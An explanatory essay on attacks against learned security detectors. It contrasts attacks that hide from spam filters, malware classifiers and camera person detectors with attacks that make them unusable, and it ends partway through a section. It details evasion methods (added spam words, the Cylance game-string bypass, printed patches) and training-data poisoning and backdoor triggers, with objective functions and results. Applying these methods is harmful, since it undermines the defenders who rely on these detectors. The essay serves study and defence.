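# Attacker goals against learned detectors: staying unnoticed versus making the detector unusable

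## What a learned detector does and the two ways to attack it

A learned detector is a model trained on past data to pick out harmful events in a stream of mostly harmless ones. Mail providers use such models to flag spam, companies to find malware and intruders, banks to detect fraud, and camera systems to locate people in images. The detector gives each event a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

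Some events that reach a detector come from attackers who know it is there and want it to fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of their methods. In a hiding attack, the attacker wants their own events to raise no alarm while the detector otherwise works as before. In a disabling attack, the attacker wants the detector to make so many errors that its owners ignore it or switch it off. How easily a defender can notice either attack depends on how the detector learns, the consequences of its errors and when the attacker intervenes. Disabling attacks may seem easier to notice than hiding attacks, and a defender who believes this will watch for quite different signs of each.

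### From training data to alarm

In supervised learning, developers collect past events, label each one harmful or harmless, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) write the trained model as a function f that maps each event x to "normal" or "intrusion". Training selects the candidate function f with the smallest total loss Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where yᵢ is the label of event xᵢ and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Developers then test the model on labelled examples they kept out of training, called a held-out set.

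That test is informative only if future events resemble past ones. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, trace most attacks to a violation of this assumption, in which the attacker changes the distribution of either the training data or the data the detector later classifies, so that the two no longer match.

When harmful examples are scarce, developers can train a detector on normal data alone to flag whatever departs from it. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, study such a detector for plants whose computers run pumps, valves and engines. A neural network predicts every sensor reading at each moment, and the residual is the largest gap between prediction and reading across all the sensors. The detector raises an alarm only if the residual stays above a threshold τ throughout a short window.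 A longer window reduces false alarms from brief spikes but also lets short disturbances through.

Papernot and colleagues note that an intrusion detector may raise an alarm only when its confidence exceeds a set threshold. An attacker can therefore avoid an alarm by keeping the detector's confidence below that threshold, even if the event still looks suspicious.

Detectors also lose accuracy over time because of drift, the ordinary change in users' habits and wear in equipment. Kravchik and colleagues point to earlier work in which drift between two recordings of the same test plant made a detector trained on the older recording useless. Owners respond by retraining on recent events, in some systems continuously. Barreno and colleagues observe that this gives an adversary the chance to influence how the detector changes. One precaution is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm, which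 forces the attacker to move gradually but doesn't stop them.

### Two kinds of error and the base rate

A detector can raise an alarm on a harmless event (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to raise one on a harmful event (a false negative, or miss). Using A for an alarm and I for a harmful event, *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines the false-positive rate as Pr(A | not I), the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, and the false-negative rate as Pr(not A | I), the share of harmful events that raise none. Raising the alarm threshold lowers the false-positive rate but increases the false-negative rate.

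Neither rate tells the owners how far to trust an alarm. For that they need the precision, Pr(I | A), which is the share of alarms that are correct, and precision depends on the base rate, Pr(I), the share of all events that are harmful. Bayes' rule connects them:

precision = Pr(A | I) · Pr(I) ÷ [Pr(A | I) · Pr(I) + Pr(A | not I) · Pr(not I)]

A hypothetical company network has 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 90 of those 100 and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

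| | Harmful events | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| No alarm | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of roughly 1,090 alarms, 90 are correct, a precision of about 8%, so analysts find a real intrusion in about one of every twelve alarms they check. This happens even though the detector catches nine in ten intrusions and almost never flags a given harmless event. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the detector, because it is right on 99.9% of events, while a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99%.

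Stefan Axelsson described this trap in intrusion detection in 2000 and called it the base-rate fallacy. He argued that effective detection needs both a low false-alarm rate and a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022) writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that there is still no clear understanding of how low the false-alarm rate has to be. In the example, it would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.009% for even half the alarms to be correct.

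Spam filters work in easier conditions. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, ran a filter over 10,075 messages, of which 3,417 were spam. It caught 99.80% of the spam with a false-positive rate of 0.06%. That is about four false alarms against some 3,410 correct ones, a precision of 99.9%. The false-positive rate is not very far from the network detector's, but the base rate is about one in three instead of one in ten thousand. An attacker who wants to exhaust the owners' patience with false alarms would therefore seem to have much less left to do against the network detector than against the spam filter.

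### What the attacker needs to be true afterwards

A hiding attack succeeds when the attacker's events raise no alarm and nothing else about the detector changes enough to make its owners investigate. This attacker benefits when people trust the detector, because they then take an empty alarm log as evidence that nothing happened.

A disabling attack succeeds when it causes so many errors that people stop acting on the alarms. The error rate this takes depends on how much the owners will tolerate. This fits a remark by Papernot and colleagues that availability, the security term nearest to this goal, is ill defined for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the whole system around it.

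*Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, by Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues, is an early statement of both goals from outside machine learning. It lists the opponents that a network of library computers preserving academic journals might face. The "Stealth" adversary wants to damage the system and must avoid detection until the damage is complete. The "Nuisance" adversary wants to discredit the system by continually raising intrusion alarms, with no intention of harming it directly. Such an adversary might hope that administrators disable or ignore the alarms "as a prelude to other forms of attack". Both adversaries can therefore have the same final purpose of getting something harmful past the defence. Successful hiding leaves the detector running and trusted, while successful disabling leaves it off or ignored, which also benefits every other intruder.

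The hiding goal could be called "anonymity", but only in the sense of going unnoticed. Anonymity usually means concealing a name, which a person can do without escaping detection. A masked burglar, for example, sets off the alarm but stays anonymous. For camera systems, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) separates attacks that hide a person from attacks on tracking, which make the software switch the identity labels it assigns to people. Someone who benefits from a switched label may still be detected as a person. The taxonomies of attacks on detectors pair availability with integrity, not anonymity.

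### Integrity, availability and other names

Integrity and availability are terms from general computer security. Integrity means that data and outputs are correct, and availability means that legitimate users can use a system when they need it. Barreno and colleagues applied the terms to learned detectors. They define an integrity attack as one that gets intrusions classified as normal, so it produces misses. An availability attack causes so many errors, both misses and false alarms, that the system becomes "effectively unusable", and one use they mention is forcing the administrator to disable the detector. Integrity attacks therefore roughly correspond to hiding and availability attacks to disabling. Newcomers easily reverse the two, because an attack on a detector's integrity sounds like an attempt to wreck it, and a hiding attacker does not want to wreck the detector.

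Later papers have not kept to these definitions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2006 paper, repeats the wording that covers both types of error. It then explains availability as a denial of service in which the filter blocks harmless items, which involves only false positives. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) distinguishes the two goals by error type alone. An attack is against integrity if it raises the false-negative rate and against availability if it raises the false-positive rate. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) does much the same, though it adds that a spammer who evades a filter leaves the filter's normal operation intact.

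Sorting attacks by error type is convenient because defenders can count errors but cannot observe intentions. It becomes unreliable when "positive" no longer means a detected threat. Papernot and colleagues class an attack that induces false positives in face recognition as an integrity attack, which is reasonable for a login system. A positive there is a match, so a false positive can admit an impostor, just as a miss by an intrusion detector admits an intruder.

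*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018), a survey of attacks on models that learn from networks of linked items, instead defines the two attacks by their effect on the system's total performance. An availability attack lowers total performance, while an integrity attack lowers performance on chosen targets and leaves the total the same or similar. This is the closest of the definitions here to hiding, because it requires overall performance to stay about the same. But the field has not settled on it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists data poisoning in general as an example of an integrity attack, and its examples of availability attacks are denial of service and the exhaustion of computing resources. Poisoning a spam filter so that it blocks good mail could count as either kind of attack.

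Graham-Cumming uses the terms type I and type II instead. A type I attack tries to get spam delivered, and a type II attack tries to cause false positives by turning innocent words into suspicious ones. (Statisticians use the reverse numbering, in which a false positive is a type I error.) As an example of type II, he cites a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

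The closest thing to an official vocabulary is the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In an "availability breakdown", an attacker deliberately disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. An "integrity violation" forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants. The availability category includes disabling a detector with false alarms, but also attacks that only slow a model down or increase its energy use.

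Vassilev and colleagues class some attacks on the detectors of industrial plants as availability poisoning, which they describe as typically degrading a model on all samples, even though the result is that "real attacks remain undetected at deployment time". In these attacks, the attacker feeds in false sensor signals when the detector is retrained. The attack by Kravchik and colleagues closely fits this description. Their attacker controls one or more sensors and plans, for instance, to report a very low water level while the tank is full, so that it overflows. Such a reading would normally trigger an alert, so the attacker first shifts the sensor's readings in small steps, each of which enters the training data, until the retrained detector accepts the planned reading as normal. Kravchik and colleagues count the poisoning as successful if the detector misses the planned attack and also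 raises no false alarms on normal data. They enforce the second requirement with an optimisation constraint that keeps the score of clean validation data at or below τ.

This is a hiding attack, because it aims to keep the detector from noticing one planned attack and fails if it causes a burst of false alarms, which would suit an attacker trying to disable the detector. The NIST listing under availability has some merit, since a detector that can no longer detect attacks isn't providing its service. Classifications also differ for centroid detectors, which flag any event too far from the average of their training data. Vassilev and colleagues put the poisoning of these detectors under availability in the NIST listing, whereas *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* classes its own poisoning attack under integrity. The difference matters because Vassilev and colleagues add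 that standard performance metrics usually expose availability poisoning, which is little reassurance against an attack designed to leave normal data undisturbed.

### The goal and the moment of attack

Part of the confusion probably comes from treating poisoning as a goal. Poisoning means tampering with the data a detector learns from, and an attacker can use it either to stay unnoticed or to make the detector unusable. An attacker can also pursue either goal by sending events to a detector that has finished training. Changing those events so that the detector misses them is called evasion, and sending events to set off alarms is called flooding. Barreno and colleagues already separated an attack's goal from whether it influences training, calling attacks that do "causative" and those that do not "exploratory".

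Graham-Cumming's own experiment poisoned a filter to get spam delivered, not to make the filter unusable. The filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He sent it spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word, so that the new "spam words" diluted the weight of the real ones. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered, and the filter's false-positive rate improved. He called the attack impractical, and the figures support him.

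The standard example of hiding from an already trained detector is a printed patch. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys and Van Ranst (2019) computed a pattern that a person can hold in front of their body so that the software fails to detect them, though it detects the same person without the patch. The table compares such cases.

| Goal | Tampering with the training data | Acting on a detector already trained |
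|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Kravchik and colleagues: false sensor readings, changed little by little, lead a plant's detector to accept a planned attack | Thys and Van Ranst: a printed patch keeps a person detector from finding whoever holds it |
| Disabling | Huang and colleagues: spam stuffed with ordinary words makes the SpamBayes filter block legitimate mail, so that its user may switch it off | *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*: junk data sets off false alarms; *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*: "ghost" detections flood a camera system |

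An attack's name is a poor guide to which cell it belongs in. The junk data in the lower right cell is called a "red herring" attack, but Huang and colleagues use the same name for an attack in the upper left, in which a worm carries spurious features while a detector is learning to recognise it, then drops them once the detector relies on them.

The attacker also chooses how narrowly to aim, independently of the other two choices. Barreno and colleagues allow for an availability attack that makes a system unusable for only one person or service, and for an integrity attacker who will accept any intrusion that gets past the detector. A backdoor attack needs both columns of the table, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and later attaches it to the events they want the detector to miss.

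## Hiding from a detector that is already trained

An attacker who cannot touch the training data has only their own event to work with. The model and its threshold are fixed, so the attacker looks for a version of the event that scores low enough to pass and still does what they wanted. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, treat this as a constrained problem. Write x₀ for the event the attacker would send if there were no detector, s(x) for the detector's score on a changed version x, τ for the threshold, and a(x) for what the change costs the attacker. The attacker then wants to

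minimise a(x) subject to s(x) ≤ τ

Lowd and Meek mostly use the cost function a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|, which adds up the changes to all the features, weighting each by how much it hurts the attacker. For a spammer, x₀ is the message with the best sales pitch, and removing the product's name hurts more than removing almost any other word.

Edits weaken a sales pitch gradually, so the cost function can account for the requirement that it still does its harmful work. A single bad edit can stop a program from running, so malware research adds a hard condition that the altered program must keep its function. A patch used against cameras must be printable and portable.

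The attacker here cares only about how the detector scores their own event, such as an email or a file. Changing the scores of other people's mail or files would gain the attacker nothing. If a spam filter began to block a company's invoices, the spammer would sell no more than before, and complaints might lead the filter's owners to retrain it so that it also caught the spam it had been missing.

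Linear detectors add up a weight for each feature and compare the sum with a threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can efficiently search for an event that passes such a detector, even if the attacker can only submit events and see whether each one raises an alarm. If the features can take any value, the attacker needs to change only the feature that lowers the score most relative to how undesirable the change is to the attacker. If the features are on or off, as when a word is either in a message or not, learning how the detector works is much harder. Even deciding whether a given feature ever makes a difference is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the attacker can evade the detector without deciding this. When all changes are equally undesirable, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds an event that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and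 the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially.

### Words added to spam

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained two linear filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum-entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters give negative weights to words that suggest legitimate mail. The spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds these "good words" until the message's total weight drops below the threshold.

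Adding random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, probably because so much spam already contained them. Common English words worked, but it took 845 to 2,110 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. The spammer could do better still by sending test messages to the filter and seeing which ones it blocked. Lowd and Meek calculated from the filters' weights how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The table gives these figures, with the number of test messages in brackets.

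| How the spammer picks the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public text with known spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words and keeps any that help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests words and keeps the strongest | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

When nobody was attacking, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. A test on held-out messages would therefore have favoured the maximum-entropy filter, even though nine words are enough to get spam past it.

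Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false-positive rate of 10%, which is very high for a mail filter. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to evade. This is expected from the formula, because a lower rate requires a higher τ, which leaves the spammer less to change. Owners who lower the rate in response to complaints about blocked mail may therefore be making evasion easier.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. It works because words that spammers overuse soon stop counting as good. In their test, adding up to 100 words to spam cut the amount the original filters blocked by 63% to almost 100%. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much as they had before it. The test favoured the defence, however, because the retraining examples had correct labels and drew on the same word lists as the spam in the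 final test. Lowd and Meek also say they are assuming that filters can retrain faster than spammers find new words.

### Malware that keeps its function

In July 2019 two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber found a similar weakness in a commercial product, CylancePROTECT, whose antivirus component used a neural network to classify programs. They added text strings from a popular video game to malicious files, much as a spammer adds good words. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes their finding that this hid all of the top 10 malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. According to SC Media, the model was biased towards the game because Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of its files, perhaps to prevent false alarms, in which case the fix for false alarms made it easier for malware to avoid detection.

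The company disputed the researchers' description of this as a universal bypass. In a statement included in Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, the company said that the technique got past one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and that it had already fixed its cloud-based scoring. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) lists the product as vulnerable before 21 July, which was three days after the disclosure. It also describes the method as working on most known-malicious files, which is closer to the researchers' account than to the company's.

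Researchers have since automated the search. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, ran five tools that alter Windows programs and test whether the result still raises an alarm. Their main target was EMBER, a 2018 detector that examines a file without running it, using features such as its size, byte statistics and imported functions. For each malicious program, they kept the altered version with the lowest EMBER score, preferring versions that had grown by no more than half. The resulting 77,943 files form two sets, one sorted by malware family and the other by type.

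After alteration, EMBER missed 98.4% of the programs it had previously detected in the family set and 92.2% of those in the type set. Those percentages are right, but the total of 77,943 files can easily give too strong an impression. Across both sets, EMBER caught 41,680 of the files before alteration and missed them afterwards. It missed about 30,770 others both before and after, and it detected the remaining 5,493 after alteration, including 3,219 that it had missed before. EMBER was already a weak detector on the family set, where it missed 57.9% of the programs before they were altered.

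Košťál and Jureček also did not check whether the altered programs still run. The tools are supposed to preserve function, but they sometimes produce faulty files. The results therefore show that the scores fell below the threshold, but not how many of the files could still do harm. The changes were also sometimes large, with one tool increasing the size of the files in the type set by more than 1,000% on average.

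Newer detectors were much harder to evade. EMBER2024, a successor trained on files from 2023 and 2024, caught 97.6% of the unaltered programs in the family set, and the tools rarely evaded it. Most of the ten leading antivirus products that Košťál and Jureček selected also resisted the tools, although some less prominent products missed many of the altered files. An earlier result they cite suggests why. A tool called AMG had learned to evade EMBER 53.84% of the time but evaded commercial products only 2.31% of the time on average, compared with 11.65% for a version that made random changes. AMG had apparently learned the peculiarities of EMBER and little about detectors in general.

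On the other side, the developers of MalwareTotal, another of the five tools, reported evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products. Košťál and Jureček found lower rates, but they had replaced the tool's packing component with a free one and retrained it, so their results do not refute the claim. *EMBER2024* (2025), which introduced the newer detector, also includes a "challenge set" of malicious files that no antivirus product flagged at first. Košťál and Jureček put their number at 6,315 and note that the new detector does substantially worse on them. Some of these files may have gone unflagged because they were new, rather than because someone had deliberately disguised them.

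### Patches that hide a person

For the printed patch of 2019, Thys and Van Ranst left the weights of the detector, YOLOv2, untouched and adjusted only the pixels of the patch. They minimised

L = α L_nps + β L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest "objectness" score in the image, where objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely a given spot is to contain any object. L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and L_tv penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The constants α and β weight these two penalties. During the optimisation, the researchers pasted the patch onto photographs of many people while randomly rotating it, resizing it and varying its brightness, so that it would not depend on one pose or one kind of light.

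The patch reduced the detector's recall, the share of people it finds, from 100% to 26.46%. A patch of random noise reduced recall only to 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. The starting figure is 100% because Thys and Van Ranst counted as people whatever the detector had found without a patch. These figures come from patches pasted into photographs. For the printed patch, about 40 cm square, Thys and Van Ranst provide video footage and say that it works quite well if the person holds it in the right position.

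A camera several metres from a patch blends neighbouring pixels and washes out the fine pattern that fools the detector, a problem that is mostly hidden when patches are pasted into images. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by grouping the pixels into larger areas of a single colour while optimising the patch. The paper reports average precision, which summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds and is 100 for a perfect detector. Against YOLOv2, the best patch reduced average precision to 16.28, compared with 24.97 for the 2019 patch and 92.23 for random noise.

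Bagley and colleagues then tested the patches physically, more systematically than the earlier study had. They placed a screen showing each patch in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. The new patches worked better than the old one at most distances and angles. However, every patch tended to weaken with distance, and the results varied erratically in ways the researchers could not fully explain. When real people moved and turned while holding a patch, both the new design and the 2019 one failed in most cases. The digital results against the same detector had improved considerably in six years, but the patches still could not reliably hide a moving person.

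### What the attacker has to know

In the patch studies, the attacker has full access to the model and so can calculate how each pixel affects the score. Outsiders seldom have such access to a bank's fraud detector or a webmail filter. The Skylight researchers came fairly close, since they could analyse the engine and model of a product on the market.

Without such access, an attacker can practise on a copy. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, describes an attacker who gathers data similar to the owners' training data, uses it to estimate the detector and studies the estimate offline. Comparing public text with known spam is a crude form of this, and Lowd and Meek point out that it resembles the way a naive Bayes filter computes its weights. How well a disguise carries over depends on how similar the two detectors are. Bagley and colleagues took their best patch, made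 for YOLOv2, and tried it on other detectors, which all had an average precision of 100 without a patch. The patch lowered this to about 34 on the smallest version of YOLOv5 but only to 78 on the largest. Average precision was 71 on Faster R-CNN and 51 on DETR, whose designs are quite different from YOLO's. In physical tests, the patches carried over so poorly that Bagley and colleagues did not report the results.

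The remaining option is to query the real detector, as the spammer does in the lower two rows of the table above. The attacker then learns for certain how this detector treats a given message, but the owners can see the queries. Lowd and Meek's procedure first finds a message that is only just blocked, then resubmits it thousands of times, each time with a different word added. The spam that finally goes out may contain 20 extra words and look like any other delivered message in the log. But the log also contains the near-copies that came before it, and many of those raised alarms because the added word didn't help and the message stayed blocked.

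Nelson and colleagues therefore count queries as a second burden on the attacker, besides that of changing the event, partly because large numbers of queries arouse suspicion. Attackers respond by spreading the queries over several accounts or sending them more slowly, and defenders use monitoring to detect repeated queries. How many queries are worth sending depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Lowd and Meek reckon that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million spam messages through, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

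If the detector returns a numerical score and not just a verdict, and the score is linear, the attacker can recover the whole model with one more query than the model has features. Adding random errors to the verdicts gives limited protection, since the attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. Nelson and colleagues warn that the detector may start raising many false alarms if its owner retrains it on the queries it receives and labels them all as harmful, including those that resemble ordinary events. An attacker trying to make the detector unusable would want that outcome.

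An attacker who runs queries on their own copy of the product leaves no record of them with the victim, unless the product sends files to its maker for scoring. A lack of suspicious queries is therefore weak evidence that nobody has been looking for a way to evade the detector.

### Missed by the model and seen by people

The constraint s(x) ≤ τ applies to only one detector, so a person or a second piece of software may still notice an input that satisfies it. Thys and Van Ranst used colour and smoothness penalties to account for the printer and the camera, and neither penalty measures how odd the patch looks to a human. A guard watching the screen would see a person carrying a 40 cm board. The patch helps an intruder only where people rely on the software to tell them when to look, though that is the reason for installing such software.

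Spam is unusual because the spammer wants a human to read the message. A list of unrelated words at the bottom might put the reader off, and software that looks for such lists could also detect the attack. Lowd and Meek note that the attacker can disguise the list as plausible prose. Hardly anyone inspects a malware file by eye, so beyond the first detector, the attacker mostly has to evade other programs, and evading a second detector is a separate problem from evading the first.

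An alteration that everyone can see may still hide its purpose. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, imagine someone who puts a patterned sticker on a bench so that a self-driving car misses the stop sign nearby, and who says when questioned that the sticker is art. To test whether such an attack is technically possible, they used five object detectors and a standard collection of everyday photographs. In each photograph they picked two objects that did not overlap and changed the pixels of one to disrupt the detection of the other, the target. They tried to make the detector miss the target, mislabel it, or make more errors across the whole image. They sampled 4,000 images for each combination of detector, attack and number of optimisation steps.

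All three attacks sometimes succeeded on all five detectors. They were more likely to succeed when the detector's initial confidence in the target was low, when the altered object was large and when the two objects were close together. By choosing pairs with all three properties, Li and Shafto made targets vanish more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% of the time on SSD, another fast detector. The other three detectors, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, were more resistant to this. On these three, the attack on the image as a whole disrupted the target more than 60% of the time.

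That last result has a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, because attacking the whole image also causes errors outside the target. In one of Li and Shafto's examples, Faster R-CNN stopped detecting a kite but also reported bananas that were not there. An attacker facing one of the sturdier detectors may have to accept stray errors that somebody could notice, whereas on YOLOv3 they can remove one object and leave the rest of the output unchanged.

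The experiment used digital images and full access to each model, so it provides little evidence about stickers on real benches. Li and Shafto also argue that the attack offers "plausible deniability", but they did not test this on investigators. They do show that an attacker can make the detector miss one object by altering another, so a defender who finds a strange sticker should also check whether the detector missed anything nearby.

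## Planting a blind spot during training

An attacker who can tamper with the training data doesn't need to disguise each event from a fixed detector. They can instead change what the detector accepts. This still counts as hiding if the altered detector treats everyone else's events much as before. Write P for the data the attacker plants, T for the events they want the detector to miss, and s_P(x) for the score that a detector trained with P gives to event x. The attacker then wants to

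maximise Pr(s_P(x) ≤ τ) for x in T, subject to |A_P − A₀| ≤ ε

Here A_P is the poisoned detector's accuracy on ordinary data, A₀ is the accuracy it would have had without the poison, and ε is a small number. Owners who test a newly trained detector on a held-out set are measuring its accuracy on ordinary data, so a poisoned detector that meets the condition passes their test and the attack goes unnoticed.

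The condition is easy to meet when harmful events are rare. If poisoning made the hypothetical network detector described earlier miss the 90 intrusions it normally catches each day, the detector would no longer catch any, yet its accuracy would fall only from 99.899% to 99.890%. Owners who watched only overall accuracy would see almost no change. To stay hidden from owners who count misses and false alarms separately, the attacker must keep both rates steady on ordinary data, so the detector must still catch other people's attacks.

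### One family or one program

Antivirus companies retrain their models on files from services such as VirusTotal, to which anyone can upload. These services label each file by running it through a pool of antivirus engines, so attackers can add files to the training data but have little control over the labels. In "clean-label" poisoning, attackers alter harmless files before uploading them, so that a model trained on the files will misjudge certain malware. The engines correctly label these files harmless, so a check for wrong labels would not catch them.

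Shapira, Berend and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, tried this on two models trained on EMBER's 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. One was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and the other was a neural network. Their first attack targets a malware family, a group of closely related programs. For a malicious program t and a similar harmless file b, it looks for the altered file x that minimises

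‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls x towards the malware in the feature space, where f(x) is the position of x. The second limits how far x moves from the harmless file, and β sets the balance between the two terms. After training on enough of these files, the model treats files near the malware family in the feature space as harmless.

Shapira and colleagues ran this attack on 234 families. When poison made up 1% of the training data, LightGBM's average detection rate for the targeted family fell from 95% to 47%. When the family was missing from the training data altogether, the rate was 39%. But accuracy on the whole test set also fell from 98% to 95%, so the model's errors more than doubled. At 8% poison, accuracy was below 90% on both models. An owner would probably notice the drop in overall accuracy even without testing each family separately, which would expose the attack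 sooner.

The second, narrower attack hides a single malicious program and leaves the rest of its family detectable. Shapira and colleagues took the harmless files most similar to that program and added three sections to each, changing some of the features that detectors use but not what the file did. They added the same sections to the malicious program as a backdoor trigger. Across 23,400 programs tested one at a time, reducing detection to zero took an average of 8.7% poison on LightGBM and 7.5% on the neural network.

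Accuracy on the test set fell from 97.87% to 97.12% for LightGBM and from 95.72% to 94.91% for the neural network. Shapira and colleagues describe the ability to classify malware as almost unchanged, but LightGBM's 0.75-point drop adds 1,500 errors on the 200,000 test files, about a third of the clean model's total. Whether the owners would notice depends on how much accuracy normally varies between retrainings. The attack is much less noticeable than the one on whole families, but ε is not negligible.

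### A trigger for any malware

A trigger that works on many malicious programs is more useful, because the attacker can poison the data once and then release a whole campaign. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) defines the attacker's goal as a strict version of the condition above. Ideally, the backdoored model classifies ordinary files exactly as a clean model would and labels any malware carrying the trigger as harmless.

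The trigger is a combination of values for a few of the 2,351 features that EMBER records for each file. The attacker gives this combination to harmless files and lets them reach the training data. If enough harmless files share the combination, the model learns to treat it as evidence that a file is harmless, and that evidence can outweigh everything else about a malicious file that has the same combination.

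To choose the features, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature pushes a model's verdict on a file towards "malicious" or "harmless". They developed two strategies, which trade power against concealment:

- The "independent" strategy picks the features with the most influence on the model and then chooses a value for each one separately. This gives the trigger great power, but after three or four features the combination no longer matches any genuine file.
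- The "combined" strategy picks features and values one after another, each time keeping only genuine files that already match the choices so far. The resulting trigger is one that hundreds or thousands of genuine files carry by chance, even at a size of up to 32 features.

Against LightGBM, the independent strategy needed only eight features and 6,000 poisoned files, which is 1% of the training data. The poisoned model recognised less than 3% of triggered malware, although a clean model had caught all of these files. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. With 0.25% poison, the best attack still made the model do worse than random guessing on triggered malware. The neural network was harder to poison, and attacking it took a larger trigger. With 1% poison, it recognised about 5% of triggered malware when the trigger had 32 features, and 0.75% when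 the trigger had 128.

| Attack | Share of training data | Detection of the chosen malware | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues: one family, LightGBM | 1% | from 95% to 47% | from 98% to 95% |
| Shapira and colleagues: one program, LightGBM | 8.7% | 0% | from 97.87% to 97.12% |
| Shapira and colleagues: one program, neural network | 7.5% | 0% | from 95.72% to 94.91% |
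| Severi and colleagues: trigger of 8 features, LightGBM | 1% | under 3% | changes by less than 0.1 points |
| Severi and colleagues: trigger of 32 features, neural network | 1% | about 5% | mostly stays close to 99.11% |

The last two rows look far better for the attacker, but they assume an attacker who can set feature values at will. Real files allow fewer changes, because altered malware must still run and the engines that label files must still judge the altered harmless ones to be harmless. Severi and colleagues also studied an attacker restricted to 17 features that can be changed in a real file, and they wrote a program that inserts the trigger into Windows files without breaking them. Shapira and colleagues, who present a competing attack, argue that the Severi attack is far less effective under such restrictions. Their own figures come from an alteration they could make to real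 files, which may largely explain why they needed seven to nine times as much poison.

The attack worked even without full knowledge of the target model or its training data. Severi and colleagues computed a trigger on one of their two models and planted it in the training data of the other. With 1% of that data poisoned, accuracy on triggered malware fell by about 82%. An attacker who had a fifth of LightGBM's training data did about as well as one who had all of it. In both cases the attacker knew which features the model used.

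A company might detect the poisoned files before training by running incoming files through its current model. When Severi and colleagues did this with the neural network, the clean model often misclassified almost all the harmless files containing the trigger as malicious. A sudden rise in false alarms on files that every antivirus engine had passed would look suspicious. The combined strategy largely avoided this, changing the clean model's accuracy on harmless files by about 0.3 points on average while still planting an effective backdoor. A company could also search the finished model for a trigger, although Shapira and colleagues regard the existing methods as tied to image recognition.

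Both studies date from 2020, and more recent work has extended the question to the tools owners use to learn when a detector has become outdated. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines models that detect drift in malware. These models have a different purpose from malware classifiers and use different techniques, so an attack that works on a classifier may not work on them. An attacker who could blind both would leave the owners with no prompt to retrain or investigate.

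### Moving the boundary a little at a time

If a detector keeps retraining on the traffic it monitors, an attacker can plant a blind spot by sending traffic that the detector accepts as normal. The attacker doesn't need to get files into a shared collection.

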